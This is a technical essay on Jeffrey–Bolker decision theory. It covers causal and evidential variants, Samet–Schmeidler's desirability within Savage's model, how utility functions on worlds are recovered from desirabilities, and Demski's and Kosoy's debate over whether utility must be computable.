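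The theorem doesn't specify what kind of supposing this is, so it supports both evidential and causal decision theory. If she supposes that she has learned C, the probabilities are ordinary conditional probabilities and the result is evidential decision theory. If she supposes that she makes C true, the result is causal decision theory.

The causal and evidential theories disagree about the twins. One twin is 90 per cent sure that her sister will choose as she does. If she also thinks she is equally likely to be nice or nasty, her probability that her sister will be nice is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5. Supposing that she makes herself act one way or the other doesn't change this. The expected payoff is 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 0 = 2.5 for acting nicely and 0.5 · 7 + 0.5 · 1 = 4 for acting nastily, so the causal theory recommends acting nastily. The evidential figures were 4.5 for acting nicely and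 1.6 for acting nastily.

This calculation used her probabilities for her own acts. If she were 80 per cent sure of being nice, her probability that her sister would be nice would rise to 0.74 and the payoffs to 3.7 and 5.44. The ranking doesn't change here, but Levi and Spohn's objection is stronger against a causal version of Jeffrey's theory than against the original.

Joyce's theorem also has drawbacks for someone who likes Jeffrey's theory because it doesn't need complete outcomes. One of its axioms requires that how much the agent likes the most specific propositions never depend on what she supposes. The theorem also treats comparisons of confidence as basic, alongside preferences. With these assumptions, the agent's probabilities are unique. Joyce doesn't consider the second assumption a drawback, because he thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational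 desire.

Savage's framework also relies on assumptions about causation. Suppose a student takes "I pass" and "I fail" as her states. In either state she is happier if she hasn't spent the week studying, so she seems to have a conclusive reason not to study. This reasoning fails because studying affects whether she passes. Joyce reports that Allan Gibbard based causal decision theory on Savage's theorem by adding conditions that exclude such cases. The agent must be certain that her acts don't influence the states, and certain of what each act would bring about in each state. She therefore needs causal beliefs before she can set up the problem.

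In Jeffrey's framework, an agent can set up her decision problem without Savage's acts, but the algebra of propositions does not distinguish what she can bring about from what merely happens. Herrmann accepts that the framework needs an addition to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something.

### The prior

Jeffrey's agent seems to need a probability for every proposition before she can value any of them. Binmore asks where the probabilities in Savage's framework come from, and the same question applies to Jeffrey's, so it doesn't favour either framework. Both require the probabilities to be consistent with one another, but neither explains any further where they come from.

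A stronger version of the objection is that the agent must start with one fixed prior and derive all her later beliefs from it, but Jeffrey's framework doesn't require this. The desirability rule constrains her attitudes at a single time, and she can revise her beliefs by some method other than conditioning as long as the new ones are coherent. The theorem does take the algebra of propositions as fixed. It applies to an agent who already has attitudes to every proposition in the algebra, and gives no rule for assigning a probability to one she has only just thought of.

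### Desirability inside Savage's model

Samet and Schmeidler bring the two frameworks together by fixing a single act. In Savage's model, what happens to the agent depends on both the state and what she does. Once she has acted, each state has exactly one consequence, and she can then hope that some events are true rather than others.

In their example, Eve has just submitted a paper to a journal and cares only about whether the editors reject it, ask for a revision or accept it. She may hope that Alice rather than Bob will handle the paper, but only because Alice is more likely to accept it. As in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of an event is Eve's expected utility given that event.

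Samet and Schmeidler prove that seven axioms on Eve's ranking of events are necessary and sufficient for a probability and a utility function to represent it in this way. Two of the axioms closely resemble Bolker's averaging and impartiality. The main departure from Bolker is an axiom about consequences. Under this axiom, if the editors accept the paper, no further information makes this better or worse for Eve. The axiom also lets us infer the consequences from her preferences, whereas Savage has to assume a list of them from the start. For example, "Alice handles the paper" can't be a consequence, because Eve would rather hear that Alice handles it and accepts it.

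The axiom about consequences limits what we can conclude from an atomless algebra. Samet and Schmeidler's probabilities have no atoms, so we can always divide "the editors accept the paper" into more specific events, but Eve doesn't care about the differences between them. An atomless algebra can therefore contain outcomes whose value doesn't depend on her beliefs, unless there is always some further detail that matters to her.

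Her ranking still doesn't determine her probabilities. In one of Samet and Schmeidler's examples, two different pairs represent the same ranking. Applied to Eve, they are:

| Consequence | Probability | Utility | Other probability | Other utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Revision | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Acceptance | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

On the first description, a revision is exactly as good as learning only that the editors have made a final decision, since acceptance and rejection are then equally likely. On the second, acceptance is three times as likely as rejection, so a final decision is worth 3/4, and a revision is also worth 3/4. Samet and Schmeidler describe the second Eve as more optimistic, because she expects better results, and more content, because she gains less by moving from a revision to an acceptance. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows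 the same freedom, and the formulas for his transformation turn the first pair into the second.

To remove it, we have to vary the act. In a 2019 draft of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler consider a family of acts, with a ranking of events for each. They require, for example, that if two acts have the same consequences throughout two events, Eve ranks those events the same way under both acts. With this and two similar conditions, a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale together represent all her rankings.

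We can tell which description is wrong from Eve's attitude to a hypothetical perverse journal. This journal accepts the paper in exactly the states where the first journal rejects it, rejects it where the first accepts it, and asks for a revision in the same states. On the first description, Eve is still indifferent between a revision and a final decision. On the second, a final decision now has only a one in four chance of being an acceptance, so she prefers a revision.

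No such journal exists, and Eve may be certain that none could. But the family must contain every act, however absurd, that gives each consequence a positive probability. It doesn't need constant acts. In a 2018 draft, Samet and Schmeidler show that a constant act can't satisfy their axioms, because Eve has nothing left to hope for if the paper is sure to be accepted.

The frameworks are therefore much closer than their starting points suggest. With one act fixed, Savage's agent ranks events just as Jeffrey's does, and her preferences likewise fit more than one set of probabilities. In this model, her probabilities become unique only when she also has preferences that depend on impossible acts, such as submitting to the perverse journal. Someone who rejects such preferences for the sake of austerity has to find the missing information elsewhere, for example in how confident Eve says she is.

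## Whether a utility function on worlds can be recovered

Jeffrey's agent doesn't need utilities for complete worlds, but some function on worlds might still fit all her desirabilities. In a discussion of his post, Demski explained that a utility function on worlds converts easily into desirabilities. He had heard that the reverse conversion is also possible but requires ultrafilters, and he hadn't found anyone who could explain it. We can build the reverse conversion from two standard theorems, and it works in most cases.

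### From worlds to propositions

Suppose an agent has a probability distribution P over worlds and a utility function u. For any proposition A with positive probability, let V(A) be the conditional expectation of u given A:

V(A) = (1/P(A)) · ∫ u dP,

where the integral runs over the worlds in which A is true. If there are finitely many worlds, the integral is just the sum of P(w)·u(w) over those worlds. Incompatible propositions have no worlds in common, so their integrals add up and V obeys the desirability rule. Bolker calls this the canonical example of a ranking that satisfies averaging.

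The conversion fails if the averages don't exist, as in the St. Petersburg game. Broome notes that the averaging axiom rules out infinite values of ν.

Bolker's theorem also doesn't always apply to the result, because the algebra may have atoms. Demski mentions that Domotor's *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) generalizes the framework considerably in this respect.

### Building worlds out of propositions

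Now suppose we have only an algebra of propositions, with P and V. Every proposition is either true or false in a world, so we can define a world as an assignment of truth values that covers every proposition and respects "not", "and" and "or". For example, if the assignment makes "there is a picnic" and "there are wasps" true, it must also make "there is a picnic and there are wasps" true. The propositions true in a world form an ultrafilter.

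Let A* be the set of worlds, in this sense, in which A is true. Marshall Stone proved in the 1930s that different propositions have different sets, that (A or B)* is the union of A* and B*, and that "and" and "not" correspond to intersection and complement. Every Boolean algebra therefore has the same structure as a collection of sets of worlds. This includes atomless algebras, though in them no proposition is true in exactly one world.

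Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, use these worlds in a version of Savage's theory. One of their examples is a doctor whose instruments measure a patient's cholesterol only to the nearest milligram per decilitre, and with some error. She assigns probabilities only to the events she can observe, which form a Boolean algebra. Pivato and Vergopoulos treat the ultrafilters of this algebra as the points of her "subjective state space", each a complete description of the world as she perceives it. They show that, under certain conditions, an ordinary probability measure on this space and a utility function on outcomes together represent her preferences.

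Their theory assumes outcomes that have their own utilities, so it doesn't provide a way to derive utilities from Jeffrey's desirabilities. We need a second theorem to do that.

### From desirabilities to a utility function

We first give each set A* the probability P(A). We also need probabilities for more complicated sets of worlds, such as those in which infinitely many propositions are all true. A standard extension theorem provides them if the probabilities of the sets A* add up correctly over infinite sequences of disjoint sets. They do, because if A* is the union of infinitely many disjoint sets B₁*, B₂* and so on, all but finitely many of them must be empty. The extension is therefore countably additive even if the agent's own probabilities are only finitely additive.

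The product ν(A) = P(A)·V(A) also adds up over incompatible propositions. Suppose every desirability lies between −K and K for some number K. Then ν(A) lies between −K·P(A) and K·P(A), so we can extend ν to the same sets of worlds, and ν is zero for every set with probability zero.

The Radon–Nikodym theorem states that when one measure is zero wherever another is, the first has a density with respect to the second. In this case the density is a function u on worlds such that, for every proposition A,

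ν(A) = ∫ u dP,

where the integral runs over A*. Dividing by P(A) shows that V(A) is the average of u over the worlds in which A is true. So whenever desirability is bounded, some utility function on worlds yields exactly the desirabilities we started with.

### An example with coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent has attitudes only to propositions about finitely many tosses. "10" stands for the proposition that the first toss is heads and the second is tails. She assigns a proposition that gives the first n digits a desirability of x + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where x is the binary fraction those digits spell, so V(10) = 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Her values are coherent. For example, "10" and "11" are equally likely, and the average of their desirabilities, 0.625 and 0.875, is V(1) = 0.75.

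A world is an infinite string of digits, such as 101010…. To find its utility, we look at the desirabilities of longer and longer initial parts of the string:

| Proposition | Desirability | Utilities of the worlds in which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Tautology | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.6875 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 1010 | 0.65625 | 0.625 to 0.6875 |

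The desirabilities approach 2/3, which is the value of the whole string read as a binary fraction. For every other string, they likewise approach that string's value, so this value is the utility of the world.

This example generalizes, because every countable, atomless Boolean algebra has the same structure as the propositions about finitely many tosses. If an agent can express all her propositions in finitely long sentences and can always split them further, we can represent her worlds as infinite strings of digits, whatever the propositions are about. We can find these worlds without exotic mathematics by listing the propositions and settling them one at a time.

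### Worlds the agent's values leave open

The limit doesn't always exist. Suppose a different agent gets a utility of 1 if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss and 0 if it comes on an even-numbered one. Before the first toss, her expected utility is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 1/3, and if the second is tails too, it returns to 2/3. In the world where every toss is tails, her desirabilities alternate between 2/3 and 1/3 forever, so they don't determine a utility for that world. Because that world has probability zero, we can give it any utility without changing the desirability of any proposition.

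In the coin-toss algebra, such exceptions always have a total probability of zero. But if the coin is fair, each individual world also has probability zero. The desirabilities therefore determine u only up to sets of worlds with probability zero, and we could change the utility of any one world, or a million worlds, without affecting V. Even if there is a definite fact about how good each world is, we can't recover it from an agent's desirabilities.

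Preferences alone determine u even less fully than a particular P and V do. Bolker's transformation of desirabilities applies to each world separately, so u becomes (a·u + b)/(c·u + d). For the agent who values strings by their binary fractions, subtracting 0.5 gives the tautology a desirability of 0, the string of all heads 0.5 and the string of all tails −0.5. With a = c = d = 1 and b = 0, the two strings become worth 1/3 and −1, while the probability that the first toss is heads rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. Both descriptions fit the same preferences among propositions, but in the first the best world is as far above the tautology as the worst is below it, and in the second it is only a third as far.

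### Unbounded desirability

In Bolker's own theory, the recovery works even if desirabilities are unbounded. Its measures are countably additive, ν is finite, and only the contradiction has probability zero. These conditions are enough for the Radon–Nikodym theorem.

On the dial where the first fraction t has a desirability of 2/√t, for t up to one half, ν is 2√t. Its density is its rate of growth, 1/√t, so stopping at 0.25 has a utility of 2. As a check, stopping between 0.25 and 0.26 has a desirability of about 1.98. Utilities grow without limit as the pointer's position approaches 0, but the averages remain finite.

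The weaker version of Jeffrey's theory, with only the desirability rule and finitely additive probabilities, is different. Suppose a gambler has a stake worth 1 unit of utility. Each toss of a fair coin doubles it on heads and reduces it to 0 on tails, and she can't stop playing. She gives n heads in a row a desirability of 2ⁿ, and any sequence that includes a tail a desirability of 0. These desirabilities are coherent, because after n heads the next toss leads to 2ⁿ⁺¹ or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 2ⁿ.

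No utility function on worlds has these averages. Any such function would have to be 0 in almost every world where a tail ever comes up, and those worlds have a total probability of 1. Its average over all worlds would then be 0, but she gives the tautology a desirability of 1.

Bolker's continuity axiom rules her out. Consider the proposition "the first toss is tails, or the first n tosses are all heads". As n grows, the proposition's desirability approaches 2, even though it narrows to "the first toss is tails", which is worth 0 to her. Bounded desirability is sufficient for the recovery but not necessary. It is enough that ν(A) be as small as we like for every A with a sufficiently small probability.

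Someone who starts from worlds will think the gambler is making a mistake, because she values a game she is certain to lose eventually. The desirability rule alone doesn't show that this is a mistake, though it seems plausible that it is. Here the two views differ about which values are coherent, not just about how to describe them.

### Strange worlds and point-free topology

Demski was right that the general construction needs ultrafilters, and in Bolker's complete algebra they are strange. Suppose that in some world the pointer stops within every interval around 0.3, however narrow. "The pointer stops at exactly 0.3" is equivalent to the contradiction, so it is false in that world. The rest of the dial can be divided into rings around 0.3, the first more than 0.1 away, the second between 0.01 and 0.1 away, and so on. "The pointer stops in some ring" is equivalent to the tautology, so it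 is true. But for each particular ring, it is false that the pointer stops there, because it stops closer to 0.3.

The world must also specify whether the pointer stops in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered ring, and which group it stops in for every other way of dividing the rings into two groups. Nobody has a method for answering all these questions consistently. Proving that consistent answers exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them.

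We can avoid this by using the positions on the dial as worlds, since the function 1/√t is already defined on them. But positions don't settle every proposition. In Bolker's algebra, "the pointer stops before 0.3" and "the pointer stops at or before 0.3" are the same proposition, yet at position 0.3 only the second description is true. So worlds that settle every proposition make some infinite disjunctions true without making any of their disjuncts true, while positions avoid this problem but leave some propositions unsettled.

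Demski compared doing without worlds to point-free topology. Ordinary topology starts with a set of points and picks out certain sets of them as open, while point-free topology starts with the open regions and how they combine, and any points come later. It allows spaces that have regions but no points. Bolker's algebra is such a space if points must respect infinite disjunctions, because only a most specific proposition could provide such a point, and the algebra has none.

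A commenter thought the analogy was imperfect because V assigns numbers to propositions, whereas a point-free version of a utility function would assign propositions to sets of numbers. We can construct such a function from V in Bolker's algebra. For any number x, let "utility is above x" be the disjunction of all propositions A such that A and everything more specific than A have a desirability above x. On the dial, "utility is above 2" is the proposition that the pointer stops in the first quarter. These propositions contain all the information in u that affects desirabilities, and we can define them without worlds or ultrafilters.

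### Looking for worlds in the completion

A commenter also suggested defining worlds as the minimal propositions in the completion of the algebra, which are the most specific ones other than the contradiction. The completion is the smallest complete algebra that contains the original one. The commenter thought that if we started with propositions about finitely many coin tosses, these minimal propositions would be the infinite strings of heads and tails.

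This doesn't work, because the completion of an atomless algebra is also atomless. Every non-contradictory proposition in the completion follows from a non-contradictory proposition in the original algebra. We can split that original proposition, so the one in the completion isn't minimal. For example, the conjunction of "1", "10", "101" and so on is the contradiction in the completion. Otherwise it would follow from a non-contradictory proposition that settles only finitely many tosses, and no such proposition implies the whole sequence.

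The completion also has no countably additive probability that agrees with the fair coin. We can list all finite sequences of tosses and extend the first to a sequence with a probability below 1/10, the second to one with a probability below 1/100, and so on. The probabilities of the extensions add up to less than 1/9. But the disjunction of the extensions is the tautology in the completion, because every proposition about finitely many tosses, apart from the contradiction, is compatible with at least one of them. Countable additivity would therefore require the tautology to have a probability below 1/9, when it must have probability 1.

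The infinite strings are ultrafilters of the original algebra. They become minimal elements if we enlarge the algebra to include every set of strings, but the enlarged algebra is much larger than the completion.

### What "no worlds" can still mean

If an agent satisfies Bolker's axioms, or has bounded and coherent desirabilities, we can construct a utility function on worlds that fits her values. The defensible way to deny that she has such a function is to claim that her attitudes to propositions are basic and that the utilities of worlds merely summarize them.

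Ordinary learning doesn't distinguish this from the reductive view. If the agent in the first coin example learns that the first toss was heads, the desirability of the tautology rises from 0.5 to 0.75 before she resets her scale. But the utility of 101010… is still 2/3, as it would be if the utilities of worlds were basic.

The difference appears when an agent's values are incoherent, as in the example of the picnic and the wasps. Each way of repairing her values leads to a different function on worlds, and only the reductive view implies that she already had one of these functions before the repair.

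The recovered worlds also need not be physical configurations, since they settle only the propositions in the agent's algebra. If the doctor has no device for measuring triglycerides and no propositions about them, her worlds don't distinguish between two patients who differ only in their triglyceride levels. The construction therefore supports the second tenet of reductive utility, that a function on worlds represents the agent's preferences, but not the first, that worlds are basically physical. Whether the function is computable is a separate question.

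A stronger claim, that there are values no set of worlds could underlie, would be more plausible if propositions didn't form a Boolean algebra. Bolker first studied averaging hoping to prove theorems about quantum mechanics, where propositions correspond to subspaces of a Hilbert space and don't obey all the laws of Boolean logic. In his 1998 talk, he pointed out that expected values of physical quantities still average there. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that if the space has at least three dimensions, we can't consistently label all these propositions true or false, so Stone's method yields no worlds. Bolker never got the theorems he wanted, and he challenged decision theorists to find a use for values of this kind.

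## Whether utility must be computable

Bounded and coherent desirabilities always fit some utility function on worlds, but that function need not be computable. The third tenet of reductive utility requires a program that, given any world w as an infinite string of zeros and ones, can approximate u(w) to within any margin ε > 0 in finite time. Every such computable function is continuous, so this requirement excludes preferences that only a discontinuous utility function can represent.

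### Why computable functions are continuous

Suppose a program computes u. Given w and ε, it reads the first n digits of w, for some n, then prints a number q within ε of u(w) and stops. If another world w′ has the same first n digits, the program prints q for w′ too, so u(w) and u(w′) are within 2ε of each other. We can make ε as small as we like, so digits far enough along the string make as little difference to utility as we like. This is what continuity means for functions of infinite strings.

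One value of n is enough for every world. Call a finite string unfinished if the program, run with margin ε, needs to read past the end of it. Suppose there were unfinished strings of every length. Then infinitely many of them would share a first digit, infinitely many of those would share a second digit, and so on. Following these digits forever gives a world on which the program never stops, which contradicts the assumption that it computes u. So there is a length N by which the program has always stopped, and the first N digits of any world determine its utility to within 2ε. We can find N by running the program on all strings of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until it stops on every string of some length.

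It follows that a computable utility function is bounded, because there are only finitely many strings of length N. This rules out the St. Petersburg game, whose prizes grow without limit. There must also be a best world. We can find one by choosing its digits one at a time, so that at each step some worlds that begin with the chosen digits have utility as close as we like to the upper limit. By continuity, the utility of the resulting world equals that limit.

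### The button

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* illustrates the restriction with a button. An agent gets 10 units of utility if she ever presses it and −10 if she never does. We can write a world as a string of digits, one per day, with a 1 for the day she presses the button and a 0 for every other day, so 0001000… is the world where she presses it on day 4.

A program could look for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. This works in every world except 0000…, where the search never ends. No program can compute the utility of every world. To compute the utility of the all-zero world to within 1, a program would have to print a number near −10 after reading some number n of zeros. It would then print the same number for any world that starts with n zeros and then a 1, even though such a world has a utility of 10.

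But the agent can still compute the values of propositions. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2ᵗ⁺¹ to pressing the button on day t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and she gives the other 1/2 to never pressing it. After n days without a press, later days have a total prior probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the probability that she will ever press is

(1/2ⁿ⁺¹) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

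Her expected utility is 10 times this probability minus 10 times the probability of never pressing, or 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | about 0.001 | −9.98 |

She can update her estimate every day without working out whether she will ever press. Pressing is worth 10, so she would do it immediately. Other propositions about finitely many days are just as easy to evaluate, because every finite sequence that includes a press is worth 10.

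The example works only because she thinks she might never press. If she were certain she would eventually press, the all-zero world would have probability zero, and we could change its utility to 10 without affecting any desirability. The function would then be 10 everywhere, which is easy to compute.

### Do agents need to compute utility?

The main argument for the third tenet was that agents must be able to use their utility functions. One commenter on Demski's post replied that people rarely evaluate final outcomes. A general can tell that an action makes victory more likely without calculating the probability of victory. Someone who sees a $100 bill on the ground can pick it up without deciding what to spend it on.

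Demski pointed out that this doesn't settle the question, because such shortcuts need a source. AlphaGo estimates the value of unfinished Go positions, but it learns to do this from the results of finished games, which it must be able to score. If people's hunches about value are similar, they might also depend on an ability to evaluate complete outcomes. But nobody gets feedback on a complete infinite history. A person learns about finitely many days at a time, so she needs a value for what happened on those days, which Jeffrey's theory provides.

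A better argument for computability is that it makes goals learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, consider an agent that doesn't know how its environment works and can experiment before settling on a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. They prove that if its goal is a computable function of infinite histories, some algorithm will probably find a policy whose expected score is within ε of the best possible. The computation it needs has a limit that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions. The proof relies on the fact that computable goals are continuous, so a finite number of steps determines the score to within a small margin. The algorithm computes that number, ignores everything after those steps, and solves the resulting finite problem by a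 known method.

This can fail for goals like the button. Suppose a woman must choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. In the first room, a bell rings with a small probability each day, and in the second it never rings. She only wants to hear the bell some day, so the first room is certain to satisfy her and the second never will. She can try out the rooms first, but however many trial days we allow her, the bell might ring so rarely that she would probably hear nothing and have to guess. If she cared less and less about later days, a bell that rare would make the first room only slightly better than the second.

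*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express "eventually" and "always". It proves that such a goal is learnable in every environment if and only if a fixed, finite number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved it. Outside this language, computability is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, since Yang and colleagues give an example of a learnable goal that doesn't meet their computability condition.

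These results show that uncomputable goals can have serious drawbacks, but someone can still have a goal that is hard to pursue. A mathematician may hope that a program searching for a counterexample to her conjecture never finds one. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If we write the search as a string with a 1 on the day it halts, her hope has the same form as the button example, with the good and bad outcomes reversed. It would be strange to tell her that she can't have this hope because she might never find out whether it came true.

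One commenter argued the opposite, that utility functions must be computable because real agents are computable and their judgements determine their utility functions. But a computable agent can keep revising its judgements, and what they converge to need not be computable. In the button example, an agent could guess −10 until she presses and then switch to 10. In every world her guesses converge to the correct utility after at most one change, although she can never be sure of −10 after finitely many zeros. Another commenter proposed requiring only this kind of convergence, with no guarantee about how long it takes, though he was not sure that we should accept such utility functions.

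### Adding a digit to the description

Perhaps the problem is just that we described the worlds badly. We could put a new digit at the start of each string, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if she doesn't. The world where she presses on day 4 becomes 10001000…, and the world where she never presses becomes 00000…. A program can now compute the utility by reading the first digit.

However, 10000… now describes no world, because its first digit means that she presses the button and the others mean that she never does. No program can reject this string after reading finitely many digits, since a 1 could still come later. Demski challenged a commenter to find a way of describing worlds that makes the button's utility computable, gives every world a description and has no invalid strings.

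Nobody can meet this challenge if a program must also be able to tell from the description whether she presses on any given day. For each day, take a description of a world where she first presses on that day. As before, we can choose digits one at a time so that every initial part of the resulting string also begins infinitely many of these descriptions. If the utility is computable, and therefore continuous, the string must have a utility of 10. But to tell whether she presses on a given day, the program reads only an initial part of the string. Some descriptions of worlds where she first presses later begin with the same part, so the program must determine that she doesn't press on that day. The string would therefore describe a world where she presses the button but not on any day, which is impossible.

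Without the requirement about individual days, the challenge is easy to meet. Let a string that starts with 0 mean that she never presses, and let strings that start with 10, 110, 1110 and so on mean that she presses on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. Let the infinite string 1111… also mean day 1. Every string is now valid, and the utility is computable because the first digit determines it. But the date is not computable, because a program that reads only ones can never conclude that she presses on day 1.

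The extra digit also conflicts with the first tenet of reductive utility, which requires basic statements to be logically independent. "She presses on day 4" implies "she presses on some day", so they can't both be basic. Another commenter suggested using two worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed". Demski replied that an agent observes only whether she has pressed so far, and two worlds aren't enough to represent what she observes.

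### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Demski's post, doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions. She thinks that we should understand the simplest interesting cases thoroughly before generalizing, and that we don't yet understand agents with computable utilities that well. Demski generalizes because he wants to include every preference a rational agent could have, so as not to rule out any that humans have.

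Kosoy also finds discontinuous utilities strange, partly because they may leave an agent with no best policy. In Demski's example, pressing on any day is a best policy, since it is always worth 10. But suppose pressing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, while never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing is then worth 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.99 on day 100. It is always better to press a day later, but an agent who always waits another day never presses and gets the worst outcome. If utility were continuous, never pressing would have to be worth 10, the limit of these values, and waiting forever would be the best policy.

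Her other objection is that the values of propositions may be uncomputable too. Demski's probabilities were easy to work with. Suppose instead that a machine operates the button. It chooses a random program by flipping a fair coin for each digit of the code, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. It then runs the program and presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps.

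The agent can compute the probability of a press on any particular day. A program can read at most n digits of its code in n steps, so she only has to check finitely many possibilities. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, usually written Ω, and no program can compute it.

To see why, suppose we knew the first k binary digits of Ω. We could run all programs side by side, adding up the probabilities of those that halt, until the total reached the number given by those k digits. Any program of at most k digits that halted later would add at least 1/2ᵏ and make Ω too large, so the remaining programs of at most k digits must run forever. If we could compute every digit of Ω, we could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

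Before the first day, the agent's expected utility is 20·Ω − 10, which is uncomputable. It remains uncomputable as days pass without a press. Let Ωₙ be the probability of a press in the first n days, which she can compute. After n days without a press, the probability that one will still come is (Ω − Ωₙ)/(1 − Ωₙ). She can't compute this probability, because if she could, she could also compute Ω.

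A computable utility function never causes this problem. If she can compute the probabilities of all finite sequences of days, she can find a number N such that the first N days determine utility to within a small margin, and then average utility over the sequences of that length. Kosoy's example therefore shows an advantage of the third tenet.

Kosoy's example doesn't refute Demski's claim that *some* agents with uncomputable utility functions can compute the values of propositions. Demski could exclude the agent in the example by requiring an agent's valuations of propositions to be computable. But then whether it is rational to care about the button would, oddly, depend on what the agent believes about how the button works, because the same utility function gives computable values with Demski's probabilities and uncomputable ones with Kosoy's.

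### Demski's replies and Bolker's axioms

When there is no best policy, Demski suggests that an agent aim to limit its loss. This works when waiting makes the press more valuable. Pressing on day 1,000 is worth 9.999, so the loss compared with the unreachable limit of 10 is 0.001. For any bounded utility function and any ε > 0, some policy comes within ε of the upper limit. This is also consistent with Bolker's theorem, because his axioms require a ranking of propositions but not a best proposition.

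Limiting the loss is harder when the agent doesn't know its environment. The woman choosing between two rooms may lose everything she cares about, and no fixed number of trial days reduces this risk in every case. Demski accepts that no method can reliably tell whether an agent will put off pressing the button forever. He would limit loss as judged by a person, who could look at an AI system's behaviour and insist that it press the button now. This may be the best one can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the button is ever pressed.

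He replies that the agent's probabilities need not be countably additive. He blames the computational difficulty on defining "she presses some day" as the set of worlds where she presses on a particular day, which makes its probability the sum of infinitely many others. An agent can never check such a sum, since she can examine only finitely many of her beliefs. If we require only finite additivity, she can choose a probability for "some day" that she can compute.

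Suppose half of all programs in the machine's language begin with an instruction to loop forever. The agent then knows that Ω is at most 0.5, so she can set the probability of "the machine presses some day" at 0.5 without contradicting her beliefs about any finite number of days. All the values she needs are now computable. But if Ω is actually 0.3, she gives a probability of 0.2 to the machine pressing the button some day, but not on day 1, day 2 or any other particular day. As days pass without a press, her probability that one will still come approaches 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and her expected utility approaches −4.29 rather than −10.

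Bolker's theorem rules this out because his axioms require probabilities to be countably additive. An agent who satisfies the axioms must therefore assign a probability of exactly Ω to there being a press on some day, and she can't compute Ω. Demski's reply is available only in the weaker version of Jeffrey's theory, which requires just finite additivity.

Even there, the reply undermines his original example. If "she presses some day" need not be equivalent to pressing on day 1 or day 2 and so on, then the agent's propositions allow 10000… as a possible world. The only strings still invalid are those that start with 0 and contain a 1 later, and a program can reject each of them when it reaches the 1. Utility then depends only on the first digit, so it is a computable function of the agent's worlds. These still aren't the worlds of the first tenet, because their basic statements aren't independent.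 But Demski needs a different example to show that computable values can exist without a computable utility function.

### Computable values without a computable utility function

Demski thought it plausible that an agent's valuations could be computable when the utility function behind them was not, but he hadn't proved it. Hoyrup, Rojas and Weihrauch provide the result he needed in *Computability of the Radon-Nikodym derivative* (2011). The Radon-Nikodym theorem recovers a function from its averages, which is also how utilities are recovered from desirabilities, and they study whether a program can do this.

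They use a more forgiving standard of computability than Demski's. The program only has to produce approximations whose average error, weighted by probability, is as small as we like, so it can be inaccurate for some worlds. By this standard, and with the probabilities in the table, the button's utility is computable. The program can print 10 if there is a press in the first n days and −10 otherwise. It is wrong only if the first press comes later, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The error is then 20, so the average error is 10/2ⁿ, which is less than 0.01 after ten days.

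This standard fits a commenter's suggestion that people can aim at things that are only usually decidable. Strange cases might make it impossible for any program to determine who won a war, but a general can ignore them if they are improbable enough.

Hoyrup and his colleagues construct a function that isn't computable even by this standard, although a program can compute its average over every interval in a large family. We can describe it with the pointer on the dial, which is equally likely to stop anywhere between 0 and 1. We number all computer programs from 0 and assign program 0 the part of the dial from 1/2 to 1, program 1 the part from 1/4 to 1/2, program 2 the part from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on.

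If a program never halts, every position in its part of the dial has a utility of 1/2. If it halts after k steps, we divide its part into 2ᵏ equal sections, so the sections are narrower the longer the program runs. The lower half of each section has a utility of 1 and the upper half has a utility of 0, which keeps the section's average utility at 1/2.

An agent with these utilities can compute the desirability of any interval that we get by repeatedly halving the dial. For an interval of length 1/1,024, for example, she needs to run at most eight programs for at most eight steps each. Any program that takes longer produces sections no longer than the interval, so the interval contains only whole sections, which average to 1/2.

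But she can't compute the utility function, even approximately on average. If she could, she could estimate the average distance of utilities from 1/2 in each part of the dial. That distance is 1/2 if the program assigned to that part halts and 0 if it doesn't, so she could solve the halting problem.

This example supports Demski much better than the button does. The agent's desirabilities are bounded, her probabilities are countably additive, and changing utilities on a set of probability zero doesn't help. Her preferences can also satisfy Bolker's axioms, but only if she has attitudes to more propositions than she can compute values for. Bolker's complete algebra includes the proposition that the pointer stops on a stripe with a utility of 1, and the probability of that proposition is uncomputable. The example is also very artificial and doesn't show that any ordinary human preference is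 like this.

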